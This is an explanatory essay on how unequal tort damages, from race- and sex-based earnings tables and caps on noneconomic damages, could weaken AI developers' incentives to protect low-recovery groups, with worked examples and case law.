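# Unequal tort damages and AI developers' incentives to prevent harm

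## How the prospect of paying damages is meant to make companies careful

Tort law lets people who are wrongfully injured claim money from whoever caused the injury. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for the United States Congress, defines a tort as "an act or omission that causes legally cognizable harm to persons or property". Its example is a surgeon who amputates a patient's right leg instead of the left. The same act can be both a tort and a crime. The state prosecutes the crime and may send the offender to prison. The victim brings the tort claim and normally receives money if it succeeds, as a business-law textbook from Lumen Learning explains.

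The tort system is meant to compensate victims and deter injurers. Economists put most weight on deterrence, partly because lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate victims. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, cites estimates that the system spends a dollar or more on lawyers, courts and the parties' time for every dollar that reaches a victim. Ordinary insurance compensates victims for much less. Shavell concludes that society would do better to rely on insurance alone if lawsuits did not also make people and companies more careful.

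Most tort claims allege negligence. The person suing must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and so caused an injury that would not otherwise have happened. Courts decide what care was reasonable by roughly weighing the danger against the difficulty of reducing it. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* A defendant is negligent if B < PL, where B is the cost (Hand's word was "burden") of a precaution, P is the probability of a loss without it, and L is the size of that loss. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Courts reserve strict liability mainly for unusually dangerous activities, such as using explosives. The law on defective products combines the two standards in proportions that vary by state.

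Negligence is the starting point for AI companies' liability. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that everyone in the United States owes a general duty of care to people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk. A developer that carelessly builds or releases a system may therefore already be liable if the system injures someone. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought it conceivable that courts would class the release of very powerful models as abnormally dangerous and apply strict liability, though judges seldom add to the list of such activities. They also found little case law on whether software counts as a product. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts adapt negligence law to foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build their applications.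 One proposal is to borrow a "malfunction doctrine" from product cases, under which the failure itself can serve as evidence against the maker.

### What a liable company pays

Damages are the money that a court orders a liable defendant to pay. Economic damages cover financial loss, chiefly medical costs and lost earnings, including future earnings, which the court must estimate. Noneconomic damages cover pain, grief, disability and lost enjoyment of life. To deter harm, damages should include both. Shavell (2002) argues in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* that both kinds of loss make people worse off, so an injurer who pays only for the financial loss may have too little reason to avoid the injury.

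American courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a defendant acted with malice or conscious disregard for others. Such damages matter much less in other countries. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, give them a different, purely economic rationale. They argue that punitive damages ordinarily make sense as a deterrent only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability altogether.

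When the victim dies, the family brings the claim. State statutes list which relatives qualify, typically a spouse, children or parents, and much of what they can recover is the financial support the victim would have given them. In many states the estate can also claim for what the victim suffered between injury and death. An award based on lost support can be very small. Parents of a young child, for instance, can often show little or no support they would have received in old age, so Shavell wonders whether toy manufacturers have enough reason to prevent fatal accidents.

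### Expected liability

A company deciding whether to pay for a precaution does not yet know who will be hurt or who will sue. It can still estimate what it will pay on average:

**expected liability = number of injuries × recovery rate × average payment**

The recovery rate is the share of wrongfully injured people who obtain any payment, by settlement or judgment. A company that cares only about averages treats a 10 percent chance of paying $100,000 the same as a certain payment of $10,000. Because the terms multiply, a change in one can offset a change in another. Cooter and Ulen's textbook chapter *Topics in the Economics of Tort Liability* illustrates this with a judge who dismisses half of all claims by coin toss and doubles the damages in the rest. Injurers would face the same expected liability and have no reason to change their precautions.

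If expected liability equals the harm done, a company that minimizes its own costs will also minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions. In Shavell's example, an accident costs the victim 100. With no precautions, the chance of an accident is 15 percent. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10 percent, while high care costs 6 and lowers it to 8 percent. Adding the cost of care to the expected harm gives totals of 15, 13 and 14, so moderate care is best for society. An injurer who must pay the full 100 after every accident faces the same three totals and also chooses moderate care.

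Now suppose courts award less than 100. Under strict liability, moderate care costs the injurer 3 and saves 5 percent of the award, so it is worthwhile only if the award is above 60. Under negligence, a careful injurer owes nothing, even for the accidents that still happen, so moderate care saves the whole 15 percent and is worthwhile as long as the award is above 20. Arlen (1998), in *Tort Damages*, credits the economist Robert Cooter with the general point that liability jumps from zero as soon as care drops below the legal standard, which can keep injurers careful even when awards fall well short of the harm.

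Arlen also reports an exception. A negligent injurer owes damages only for accidents that proper care would have prevented. If courts apply that test exactly, an injurer who takes no care pays for only 5 of every 15 accidents, and the award needed to induce moderate care goes back up to 60.

All this concerns the care level, meaning how carefully a company does something. The activity level is how much of it the company does, or where. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared how the two rules affect each level. In the later textbook version, each outing of a risky activity costs 3 in care and causes expected harm of 10. A third outing is worth only 9 to the injurer, less than its total cost of 13, so society would be better off without it. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm as well as the care, and so stops at two outings. Under negligence, an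 injurer who has taken proper care owes nothing for the harm, and so goes out a third time because the outing is worth more than the 3 spent on care.

For an AI company, testing a system on the kinds of people who will use it counts as care, while how many users it has and which countries or clinics it launches in count as activity. Courts rarely find a company negligent for doing too much of something it does carefully. Shavell extends this point to any conduct that courts would find hard to write into a standard of care, and gives research and development as an example.

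### Two groups of users

Suppose a company offers an AI medical adviser to two groups of users, A and B. A flaw in the program will seriously injure ten people in each group unless the company fixes it, and each injured person will suffer a loss equivalent to $2 million. The company can fix the flaw for either group separately, at a cost of $4 million per group. The figures are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
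|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries without the fix | 10 | 10 |
| Total harm | $20 million | $20 million |
| Recovery rate | 40% | 10% |
| Average payment | $2 million | $600,000 |
| Expected liability | $8 million | $0.6 million |
| Cost of the fix | $4 million | $4 million |
| Effect of the fix on the company's costs | saves $4 million | adds $3.4 million |

The company fixes the program for A and leaves B exposed, although spending $4 million would prevent $20 million of harm in each group. It can reach this result just by comparing the cost of each fix with the damages it expects to pay, without any hostility toward the people in B.

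Either of B's disadvantages alone would have brought expected liability below the cost of the fix. If people in B recovered as often as people in A but still received $600,000 each, expected liability would be $2.4 million. If they received the full $2 million but only 10 percent of them recovered, expected liability would be $2 million.

The arithmetic is simplest under strict liability, but a negligence rule gives the same answer. The fix costs far less than the harm it prevents, so under Hand's formula a company that leaves the flaw in place is negligent toward both groups. But its negligence costs it money only when someone obtains a payment. In B the company can spend $4 million on the fix and avoid liability, or it can be negligent and expect to pay $0.6 million. Shavell lists expecting to escape suit as one reason some injurers knowingly take less than due care. In Cooter's argument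 a jump in liability protects victims, but in B that jump is only $0.6 million, which is too small to justify the fix to the company. The example also assumes the same recovery rate under both rules, though in practice having to prove carelessness probably lowers it.

Low awards could also weaken the negligence rule by lowering the standard of care. Arlen describes an argument by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell that courts need to know the size of the harm to decide how much care was due, so a court that mismeasures harm will also tend to get the standard wrong. A court that valued each injury in B at $600,000 would put the total harm at $6 million. It would still expect the company to spend $4 million, but it would excuse the company from making a $7 million fix that was also well worth making.

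People in A are also not fully protected. The company's expected liability there is $8 million, less than the $20 million of harm, so it saves money by skipping some worthwhile precautions. Economists call this underdeterrence. The shortfall does not affect the company's decision about the $4 million precaution in A, because a shortfall changes what a company does only when it takes expected liability below the cost of the precaution. In the example, the company would make a fix costing less than $0.6 million for both groups, and one costing between $0.6 million and $8 million for A only. It would make a fix costing more than $8 million for neither group, even though spending up to $20 million would be worthwhile. How often companies would protect one group and not the other in the real world depends on what precautions cost, so it cannot be determined from the size of the gap in awards alone.

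Real companies' incentives also depend on things the formula leaves out. Companies pay lawyers even when they win, and Cooter and Ulen observe in *Topics in the Economics of Tort Liability* that expensive litigation discourages some victims from suing but also gives injurers an extra reason to avoid being sued. Many companies carry liability insurance, which weakens their incentive to be careful unless the insurer can observe how careful they are and charge careless companies more. And a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of damages is weaker for harms large enough to bankrupt it.

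Even without the courts, customers might also give firms a reason to be careful by avoiding dangerous products. Shavell compares a careless firm that charges 10 for its product with a careful one that charges 12. If buyers know that the expected harm is 9 from the careless firm's product and 3 from the careful firm's, they compare full prices of 19 and 15, and the careless firm loses its customers. This works only if buyers can judge each firm's risk. Shavell doubts that they usually can with complex products or medical services, and an AI health adviser resembles both. People in B who cannot tell that the program gives them worse answers have no reason to stop using it.

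### The argument in six steps

The example shows that unequal damages could lead a developer to neglect some of the people it puts at risk. The claim that they actually do so, and that lawmakers or courts should respond, has six steps:

1. For the same injury, awards are lower for some groups of people, among them the poor, the old and the marginalized.
2. Fewer injured members of these groups recover anything at all.
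3. Companies respond to expected liability when they decide how careful to be.
4. AI developers can foresee which people their systems will harm, and can influence it.
5. AI developers therefore protect these groups too little.
6. The law should correct this.

Either lower awards or lower recovery rates can reduce expected liability, so the argument could hold if only one of them turned out to be real, or if they affected different groups. But it depends on companies responding at least somewhat to expected liability. A company that repaired every flaw it knew of, or that feared bad publicity far more than lawsuits, would treat A and B alike.

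The ability to foresee and influence who is harmed matters because the company in the example could buy protection for each group separately. If a single $8 million repair protected everyone instead, the company would make it because it would cost less than the combined expected liability of $8.6 million. People in B would then be safe largely because people in A can sue.

Whether the law should correct the gap depends partly on what counts as harm. In the example, everyone injured loses the equivalent of $2 million, so leaving B unprotected forgoes $16 million of net benefit, and one can object to that without any view about fairness between groups. Real victims lose different amounts of income, and someone who measures harm partly by lost income can regard some of the difference in awards as accurate. Shavell generally leaves the distribution of well-being out of the analysis, arguing that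 taxes and transfers can offset a legal rule's effects on rich and poor. But he grants that people who doubt governments will do this may judge legal rules partly by their effect on distribution.

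## How courts put a figure on lost earnings

The first step of the argument is that courts award some people less than others for the same injury. Lost earnings are the easiest part of an award to check, because courts calculate them from the victim's own income or from statistics about people like the victim. They can also be the largest part in cases such as childhood lead poisoning.

### From an annual wage to a lump sum

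American courts normally award one sum to cover the rest of the victim's life. Forensic economists testify as experts for either side and propose figures, which the judge or jury may accept or adjust. The economist first estimates what the victim would have earned each year without the injury and subtracts whatever the victim can still earn. These yearly losses are then added up over the victim's remaining working life, which the economist usually estimates from a table showing how many more years an average person of that age will work.

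Wages tend to rise over time, and money paid today can earn interest until the victim needs it. So economists increase each future year's loss by the expected growth in wages and then discount it to present value, meaning the sum that would grow to the required amount if the victim invested it now. For a loss that falls t years from now:

**present value = (earnings without the injury − earnings with it) × ((1 + wage growth) ÷ (1 + discount rate))^t**

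Suppose an injury ends a career that pays $50,000 a year, wages grow by 3 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent. Twenty years from now the job would have paid about $90,300 a year, and the victim needs about $41,200 today to replace that one year's pay.

The ruling in *United States v. Bedonie* (Cassell 2004), a federal case in Utah, includes a full calculation of this kind. A drunk driver had killed Brian Johnson, a 22-year-old Native American man. The calculation was for restitution in a criminal case, but economists use the same method in tort cases. Paul Randle, a court-appointed economist, assumed that Johnson would have worked for about 37 years at the wage of a high-school graduate. He assumed the wage would grow by 4.28 percent a year, the average for American workers over the previous 25 years, and discounted future earnings at the average return on Treasury bills. He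 also multiplied the wage by 58 percent, the ratio of Native American men's wages to white men's. The result was $433,562, compared with $744,442 without the 58 percent adjustment.

Other assumptions changed the figure too. If Johnson had gone on to some further education, as he planned, the unadjusted loss would have been $850,959. If he had spent his life earning the $1,500 a year he had made by selling art in high school, it would have been $40,907.

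### Victims without an earnings record

An economist estimating lost earnings can start from the person's wage if they are an adult with a steady job. Children have no such wage, so economists use national averages. Federal agencies publish wages and life expectancy separately by race and sex, and economists can build working-life tables the same way, so someone has to choose between those figures and blended tables that cover the whole population.

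In *Biased Damages Awards*, Dominioni shows how much the choice matters with the example of a two-year-old who would have worked for 35 years. He multiplies each group's mean income in 2015 by 35. He does not discount, and the incomes are more than a decade old, so his totals are not what a court would award today. The last column below adds discounting, assuming that the child would have started work 18 years after the award and that the discount rate is 1 percentage point above annual wage growth.

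| | Mean income, 2015 | Dominioni's total | With discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| White boy | $60,448 | $2,115,680 | $1.49 million |
| Black boy | $38,846 | $1,359,610 | $0.96 million |
| White girl | $36,275 | $1,269,625 | $0.89 million |
| Black girl | $30,710 | $1,074,850 | $0.76 million |

Discounting shrinks every figure by the same proportion. With or without it, the black girl's loss comes to about half of the white boy's.

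Dominioni gives all four children the same 35 years of work. In practice, the tables can lower the years of work as well as the wage. In *Reilly v. United States*, a 1987 malpractice case about a girl who suffered brain damage at birth, an economist cut her expected working life by 40 percent based on a survey of women's work histories between 1978 and 1980. The judge rejected the cut. The same cut would have left the white girl in Dominioni's example with 21 years of work and lost earnings of $761,775.

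Some of the tables have also been very old. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first published working-life tables in 1950, and in 1986 it added versions split by race and by education, using data from 1979 and 1980. The tables split by race estimated that black people's working lives were nearly seven years shorter than white people's. The Bureau never updated them. Fewer than 5 percent of forensic economists surveyed in 2012 still used the Bureau's tables, down from 73 percent in 1991. But New York's model jury instructions still reprinted them in 2014.

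Life-expectancy tables mainly affect other parts of the award. Courts use them to estimate how long the victim will live, and so the cost of future medical care and sometimes damages for pain and suffering. Dominioni reports an American life expectancy of about 81 years for women and 76 for men, and 79 for white people and 75 for black people. Using tables split by sex therefore tends to raise a woman's award for future care but lower her award for lost wages, while using tables split by race lowers both awards for a black victim.

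### What American courts have decided

For most of the twentieth century courts accepted these tables with little discussion. Randle told Cassell that in thousands of calculations nobody had ever asked him for race- and sex-neutral figures in a death case. Both the prosecution and the defense in *Bedonie* wanted the adjustments, but Cassell rejected them. He relied on his discretion, without deciding whether the adjustments were constitutional. He reasoned that the defendants had taken away their victims' chance to do better than their group's average, so the defendants should have to prove that any reduction was justified. He ordered the driver to pay $446,665, which is 60 percent of the neutral figure for a high-school graduate.

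An appeals court later reversed that order because Cassell had lacked the power to reopen a sentence that was already final. But it let his approach stand in a companion case about a three-month-old girl, also Native American, whose father had killed her. Randle's adjusted figure for her was $171,366 and his neutral one $308,633, both assuming that she would not have finished high school. Part of the difference arose because Randle had no sex-neutral table of working life and used the men's table for the neutral figure. Henry (2007), in *United States v. Serawop*, wrote for the appeals court that Cassell had been free to use the neutral figures, but the ruling does not oblige other judges to do the same.

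The constitutional question came up in New York four years after *Bedonie*. James McMillan was paralyzed in a ferry crash the city was responsible for, and he claimed for pain, suffering and medical care. Trial evidence suggested that black people with spinal cord injuries die sooner than others with such injuries, which would have reduced the estimated cost of his future care. In *McMillan v. City of New York*, Judge Weinstein (2008) refused to use this evidence. He argued that racial categories are too crude to predict how long one person will live, and that much of the gap between black and white Americans reflects income and neighborhood. One study he cited found that black residents of New York's better-off areas lived about as long as white Americans nationally. He also held that lowering an award because of the victim's race violates the constitutional rights to equal protection and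 due process. But he still used figures for men. He was asked only about race, and the city had not tried to defend the racial statistics.

In *G.M.M. v. Kimpson* (2015), Weinstein extended this rule to ethnicity and to lost earnings. Lead dust in a Brooklyn apartment had poisoned a boy who was not yet four when the case came to trial. His lost earnings depended on how far he would have gone in school. The landlord's lawyer pointed out that few Hispanic men obtain advanced degrees, and the landlord's economist relied on figures showing that 13.1 percent of Hispanic men had at least a bachelor's degree. But the boy's father had a bachelor's degree and his mother a master's. Weinstein stopped the questioning and told the jury to consider the boy and his family rather than Hispanics in general.

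The landlord's economist then recalculated the loss as $2,509,542 if the boy would have earned a bachelor's degree and $1,384,776 if he would have stopped after high school. Excluding ethnicity helped this child because his parents were well educated. A child whose parents had left school early could still have received the lower figure, because the ruling allows evidence of parents' education. The jury, which was not bound by any economist's estimate, awarded the boy and his mother $2,005,000 in total damages.

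Weinstein's two rulings come from a trial court, so other judges need not follow them. Neither ruling decides whether courts may use tables split by sex, or how they should treat disability. A few years later, Dominioni still described the use of blended tables in the United States as an exception.

### State and federal legislation

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 41* (2019) forbids courts to reduce damages for lost earnings because of race, ethnicity or gender. The legislature cited a survey in which nearly half of forensic economists said they considered race when projecting an injured person's earnings, and 92 percent said they considered gender. If those figures are right, economists have adjusted for gender much more often than for race, although the best-known rulings concern race.

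The statute prevents reductions, but its summary does not mention increases. It also covers only lost earnings, so it does not directly address the problem in *McMillan*, where a shorter life expectancy would have reduced damages for medical care. New York, by contrast, has left much to its judges. Its model jury instructions included the old race-based tables, with a warning that the underlying statistics might be unreliable, and allowed experts to challenge those statistics.

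The *Fair Calculations in Civil Damages Act of 2025*, a bill in Congress, would stop federal courts from considering race, ethnicity or sex when they project a victim's earnings. The ban would not bind state courts, which hear most injury claims. For those courts, the bill would only require the Secretary of Labor and the Attorney General to write guidance. Senator Cory Booker and Representative Sean Casten introduced the bill in June 2025, after versions in 2016 and 2023 had failed. In July 2026 the bill tracker PolicySoup still listed the Senate version as in committee, with no hearings or other activity. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

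### Whether an award should reflect unequal wages

Defenders of the older practice argue from the purpose of compensation, which is to put victims where they would have been without the injury. If women earn less than men on average, they say, a blended table will overcompensate the typical girl and undercompensate the typical boy. The government took this position in *Bedonie*. It wished that all groups had the same earning potential, but argued that the wage data reflected "economic reality" and were relevant to what the victims had lost. The ordinary rules of evidence also favor admitting the tables. As Anthony Sebok explains in *Judge Jack Weinstein's Ruling Barring the Use of Race*, a FindLaw column, courts generally let each side present whatever is relevant, provided it does not inflame the jury's prejudices.

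One reply is that the tables are less accurate than they look. They record what people earned in the past, but a two-year-old injured in 2015 would still have been working in the 2060s. Women and minorities have gained ground over recent decades, so tables based on past earnings will tend to underestimate their losses. Dominioni gives an example of a similar error in life expectancy forecasts. In 1995 the Census Bureau projected that a black boy born in 2015 would live 62.5 years, but by 2014 the actual figure was already 72.5. The forecast for white boys was too low by only about four years.

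Group averages also hide large differences within the group. Dominioni notes that some subgroups of Asian Americans are better off than white Americans on several measures, while others are worse off than the average black American. Evidence about a child's family and schooling may well predict the child's future earnings better than race does.

These points weaken the case for tables split by group but do not quite defeat it on its own terms. Blended tables are also averages, and they hide even more variation. Ronen Avraham and Kimberly Yuracko, the legal scholars whose work Dominioni builds on, suggest that blended tables may reduce the spread of errors because they rest on more observations, but Dominioni notes that this is not mathematically guaranteed. If today's wage gaps last another forty years, figures split by group will have been more accurate on average.

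The other reply is that a court that copies the wage gap into an award makes the victim bear discrimination a second time, because some of the gap results from discrimination. This reply holds regardless of who forecasts better. Weinstein relied on a Supreme Court decision about child custody, which held that judges may not give effect to other people's racial prejudice, even when that prejudice will affect the child. In a 1978 pension case, the Supreme Court held that an employer could not charge women more because women live longer. Women do live longer as a group, but that did not justify applying the generalization to each woman. Neither case was about tort damages, so they support the argument by analogy.

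Cassell also argued that, since nobody can know what a dead or brain-damaged child would have earned, the wrongdoer who caused the uncertainty should bear the risk of it. That is a reason to resolve doubts in favor of all victims, including white boys. Kenneth Feinberg came close to doing this for working life when he ran the fund that compensated victims of the September 11 attacks. He gave every victim the working life of an average man in the labor force, which raised the figure for women without lowering it for anyone. Averaging everyone's wages would instead reduce white boys' awards. Economists also disagree about whether awards that track earnings are efficient, which depends on how injurers respond to them.

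### Other countries

Courts in France, Italy and England do not use tables split by race, according to Dominioni. Italian authorities mostly do not collect data on race. The three countries differ in their use of tables split by sex.

French courts multiply the yearly loss by a number that depends on life expectancy. They may base the yearly loss on the minimum wage, the national average wage or the average wage in an industry, none of which is split by sex. The multiplier does differ by sex, and is higher for women because they live longer. French courts make no deduction for women's shorter average working lives, so, other things being equal, a woman receives more than a man for the same loss of income. The Italian method is similar, although until 2015 many Italian courts used multipliers derived from the 1911 census, when average life expectancy was under 55 years.

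English courts are closer to American ones. They use the Ogden Tables, an official set of multipliers that a panel of actuaries and lawyers updates. The tables adjust for life expectancy, which favors women, and then for the chance of being out of work, which favors men. In *Van Wees v. Karkour* (2007) an English judge accepted that an award should reflect the gap between men's and women's pay, but expected the gap to narrow and took that into account.

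Weinstein reports in *McMillan* that Canadian courts have refused to use wage figures specific to women. He cites *Walker v. Ritchie*, a 2003 Ontario decision that relied on statistics for the whole population. But Canadian courts may not have stopped calculating women's losses differently altogether. A 2004 article in a Canadian law journal, which Weinstein cites in *Kimpson*, still objected to deductions that courts made only for women.

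Israel offers a test of what happens without such tables, because its courts may not rely on statistics by ethnicity or sex. Judges start from the victim's wage before the accident, up to three times the national average, and then consider whether it would have risen. Researchers examined 236 rulings on serious road accidents, nearly all from 1988 to 2018, and compared the judges' estimates of what each victim would have earned without the accident. They inferred from names whether a judge would have seen each victim as Arab, as a Mizrahi Jew (with family from the Middle East or North Africa) or as an Ashkenazi Jew (with family from Europe).

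The researchers compared people with the same wage before the accident and took account of age, the year and the severity of the disability. Judges' estimates of future monthly pay were 2,556 shekels lower for Mizrahi Jews than for Ashkenazi Jews, and 2,751 shekels lower for Arabs. The median monthly wage was about 7,500 shekels. Estimates for women were 693 shekels lower than for men. The gaps hardly changed when the researchers also took account of occupation. For a Mizrahi victim who could never work again and had 20 working years left, the difference would come to about 613,000 shekels before discounting.

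The gaps appeared only where judges had to predict a victim's career. Awards for medical expenses and for pain and suffering did not differ between the groups. This pattern is consistent with judges relying, knowingly or not, on beliefs about how well each group does at work. But the sample is small and excludes cases that settle, which are the great majority. Judges may also have known things about victims' prospects that the rulings do not mention. The study cannot show that bias caused the whole difference, but it does suggest that banning the tables may not be enough to equalize awards.

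### What blended tables leave unchanged

Even if judges applied blended tables perfectly, large differences in awards would remain, because the tables matter mainly for people with no earnings record. An adult's award usually starts from their own pay. Suppose the same accident leaves an engineer and a cleaner, both 40, unable to work for the 25 years until they would have retired. The engineer earns $150,000 a year and the cleaner $30,000. Ignoring wage growth and discounting, the engineer's lost earnings are $3.75 million and the cleaner's are $750,000. The calculation does not use race or sex, but the awards still reflect any inequality that helped determine who became an engineer and who became a cleaner.

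Courts can use family background instead of race to estimate what a child would have earned. French, Italian and English courts all consider the parents' social position, and *Kimpson* allows American courts to do so. Laura Greenberg, a legal writer whom Weinstein quotes, objects that this assumes poor children will be held back by whatever held back their parents. One alternative is to treat every child as average unless there is evidence to the contrary. Another is to use a single figure for everyone. In 1991 a federal court in Washington did this for a child with one black and one white parent, using the average earnings of all American college graduates.

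Disability can lower both the wage and the number of years that a court uses to calculate lost earnings. A person who worked part time or not at all because of an earlier disability has less income to lose, and the Ogden Tables include an explicit reduction for disabled workers. American experts may also assume a shorter life expectancy because of an earlier illness. California's statute does not prohibit either adjustment. The bill in Congress provides only for a study of how courts should treat disability and age.

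Someone who looks after children or elderly relatives without pay has no wage to replace. Courts can instead count the cost of hiring someone to do the work, but this figure also tends to be low because care workers earn little. A retired person has no lost earnings except from occasional work.

These differences are proportionally smaller once the other parts of the award are included. If the engineer and the cleaner each need $3 million of medical care, the engineer's economic damages are $6.75 million and the cleaner's $3.75 million, a ratio of less than two to one, although the engineer earned five times as much. A badly injured child from a poor family may need decades of expensive care and receive a large award for that reason alone. Retired people have fewer years of care ahead of them. If the injury kills them, they need no future care, and most of what their families can claim is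 noneconomic.

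## Pain and suffering awards and the caps on them

In principle, noneconomic damages do not depend on what the victim earns. A jury may value a cleaner's pain and an engineer's equally, so these damages tend to make up a larger share of the award for people with little or no pay to lose. A cap on these damages therefore reduces an award by the largest proportion when the award contains little else.

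Jurors have no table for valuing pain, and they may not treat everyone alike. The Maryland Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, cites a 2022 law-review article on racial gaps in awards for pain and suffering. Still, compensation for pain and suffering is the part of an award that could most easily be the same for rich and poor.

California has the best-known cap. The state's Medical Injury Compensation Reform Act (MICRA) of 1975 limited noneconomic damages in medical malpractice cases to $250,000 but did not limit economic damages. Jurors decide the award without knowing about the limit, and the judge then reduces any noneconomic damages above it to the maximum.

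### Equal pain and unequal wages

Suppose the same careless act injures a manager, a part-time cleaner and a retired person. Each needs $100,000 of medical care, and a jury values each one's pain and disability at $1 million. Only their lost earnings differ.

| | Manager | Cleaner | Retired person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Lost earnings | $900,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
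| Noneconomic damages | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Award without a cap | $2,000,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Award with a $250,000 cap | $1,250,000 | $450,000 | $350,000 |
| Reduction | 37.5% | 62.5% | 68% |

The cap cuts each of the three awards by $750,000, which lowers the cleaner's award from 60 percent of the manager's to 36 percent. If every victim collected the full award allowed, a company that could prevent one of these injuries for $500,000 would save money by protecting any of the three victims without the cap, but only the manager with it.

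The example assumes that the jury awards everyone the same amount for pain. If it awarded the retired person only $300,000, reasoning that an older person has fewer years to live with the injury, the cap would remove just $50,000. A cap can even narrow differences in noneconomic damages, because it reduces every award above it to the same amount, but it leaves the differences in lost earnings in place.

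Indiana, Nebraska and Virginia instead limit the whole award in malpractice cases. With a $1 million limit, all three people in the example would receive $1 million, and the manager would lose the most.

### Verdicts in California

In *Changing the Medical Malpractice Dispute Process* (2004), Pace, Golinelli and Zakaras of RAND, a nonprofit research institute, examined 257 California malpractice trials that plaintiffs won between 1995 and 1999. Judges applied the cap in 45 percent of them. Together with the few other changes MICRA required, this reduced what defendants owed by 30 percent (from $421 million to $295 million, according to HCPLive, a medical news site). The amount plaintiffs kept after paying their lawyers fell by only 15 percent, because MICRA also limits lawyers' fees. The 30 percent figure matters more for deterrence, which depends on what defendants pay.

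The cap affected death cases more than injury cases. Judges applied it in 58 percent of death cases and 41 percent of injury cases. When they did, the median award fell by 49 percent for a death and 28 percent for an injury. RAND's *What is the likely effect of Proposition 46 on trial awards* explains that juries award relatively little for financial loss in death cases, so most of the money is noneconomic. Judges also capped 71 percent of awards to babies under one year old. Many of the people who lost the largest share of their awards had economic damages of about $100,000 or less but a great loss in quality of life. Some lost two-thirds or more of their awards, much like the cleaner in the example.

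RAND (2004) noted that the study did not examine whether the cap affected demographic groups differently. In *The Hidden Victims of Tort Reform*, Finley (2004) examined this by applying the cap to 131 California malpractice verdicts from 1992 to 2002, all for adults whose injuries could have happened to either sex. She calculated that the cap cut women's average award by 48.4 percent and men's by 40 percent.

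Some of Finley's arithmetic is wrong. She selected only verdicts with more than $250,000 in noneconomic damages, so the average award after the cap should equal average economic damages plus $250,000. Her figure is about $115,000 too high for women and $70,000 too low for men. The last two rows below correct this.

| | 67 women | 64 men |
|---|---|---|
| Average economic damages | $268,754 | $1,216,112 |
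| Average noneconomic damages | $958,657 | $1,125,883 |
| Average award before the cap | $1,227,411 | $2,341,995 |
| After the cap, according to Finley | $633,850 | $1,396,112 |
| Economic damages plus $250,000 | $518,754 | $1,466,112 |
| Corrected reduction | 57.7% | 37.4% |

The correction widens the gap between women and men, so it strengthens Finley's conclusion, but it supports her explanation less well. Finley writes that juries consistently award women more than men for noneconomic harm. They did in her samples from Maryland and Florida, but in these California cases men received more. Women lost a larger share of their total awards to the cap because their economic damages were less than a quarter of men's. The median woman's award was 94 percent of the median man's before the cap and 59 percent after it.

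Finley left out verdicts below the cap, so her percentages apply only to people whom the cap affected. In the RAND study, they were fewer than half of the plaintiffs who won. Her sample cannot show whether women reach the cap more often than men. She took her cases from commercial verdict reports, which overrepresent large awards. She began the research as an expert witness in lawsuits against caps, and a trial lawyers' endowment helped fund it.

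Finley's evidence on older people is weaker. She concludes that the elderly lose a greater share of their awards, but she had only 18 cases with plaintiffs who were over 65 or retired, and their average award fell by 34.6 percent, less than the reduction for either women or men in the full sample. Juries had given these older plaintiffs an average of $528,000 in noneconomic damages, about half the average for adults in general, so less of their money was above the cap.

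Another study of California verdicts, by David Studdert, Tony Yang and Michelle Mello, found that the cap led to inequitable payouts across different types of injury, according to Insurance Journal's *Flat Caps on Damages Unfair, Says Harvard Study* (2004). But the cap affected elderly and younger plaintiffs about equally, according to the literature review in *How Do the Elderly Fare in Medical Malpractice Litigation* by Paik, Black and colleagues (2010).

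The effect on children who die is much clearer, although Finley found only eight such cases. Their families' damages averaged $31,633 for economic losses and $1,361,875 for noneconomic losses. The cap reduced the average award by 80 percent, to $281,633. In 21 cases in which the child survived, the average award after the cap was about $7.7 million, because many of these children needed a lifetime of expensive care. On average, a negligent hospital would have owed about 27 times as much if the child survived than if the child died.

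A 2022 law raised California's limits to $350,000 for injuries and $500,000 for deaths from January 2023, with yearly increases until they reach $750,000 and $1 million in 2033. In 2026 they are $470,000 and $650,000. At the 2026 limit for injuries, the cleaner in the example would receive $670,000 and the retired person $570,000, so the $500,000 precaution would again be worthwhile for both.

The new limits are still well below the original one in real terms, since $250,000 in 1975 was worth about $970,000 in 2007. Higher limits may still leave defendants with much of their savings. RAND estimated that if the cap had risen with inflation to $774,000 in 1999, judges would have applied it to only 19 percent of the verdicts. Defendants would still have saved 21 percent, because a few very large awards made up so much of the money.

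### Payouts in Texas

Defendants pay less than juries award. In *Do Defendants Pay What Juries Award*, Hyman, Black and colleagues matched Texas malpractice verdicts with the payments that followed. Defendants paid only 46 percent of what juries had awarded, mainly because insurers rarely paid more than the limit of the doctor's policy. Capping a $5 million verdict therefore makes little difference if the victim would have received only $500,000.

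In 2003 Texas capped noneconomic damages from doctors at $250,000, with up to $500,000 more if hospitals or similar institutions are also liable. Hyman and his co-authors applied this cap to malpractice payments that insurers had made before it existed. Hyman's post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *Damage Caps and Medical Malpractice Litigation*, reports that the cap would have reduced payouts by 27 percent in cases that went to trial and by 18 percent in cases that settled, which were 97.5 percent of the total.

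In tried cases, the average reduction was 23 percent for patients who had died and 12 percent for survivors, and 19 percent for unemployed patients and 11 percent for employed ones. Both differences were statistically significant. The reduction was 19 percent for elderly patients and 14 percent for younger adults, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The largest effect was on unemployed adults under 65 who had died. Their total payouts would have fallen by 53 percent, compared with 17 percent for employed adults who had died, though there were few such cases.

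Paik and colleagues report that in settled cases, total payouts would have fallen by 31 percent for the elderly and 16 percent for younger adults. But the average cut per case was only 8 percent for the elderly and 5 percent for younger adults, and that difference was again not significant. A few large settlements probably account for much of the gap in the totals.

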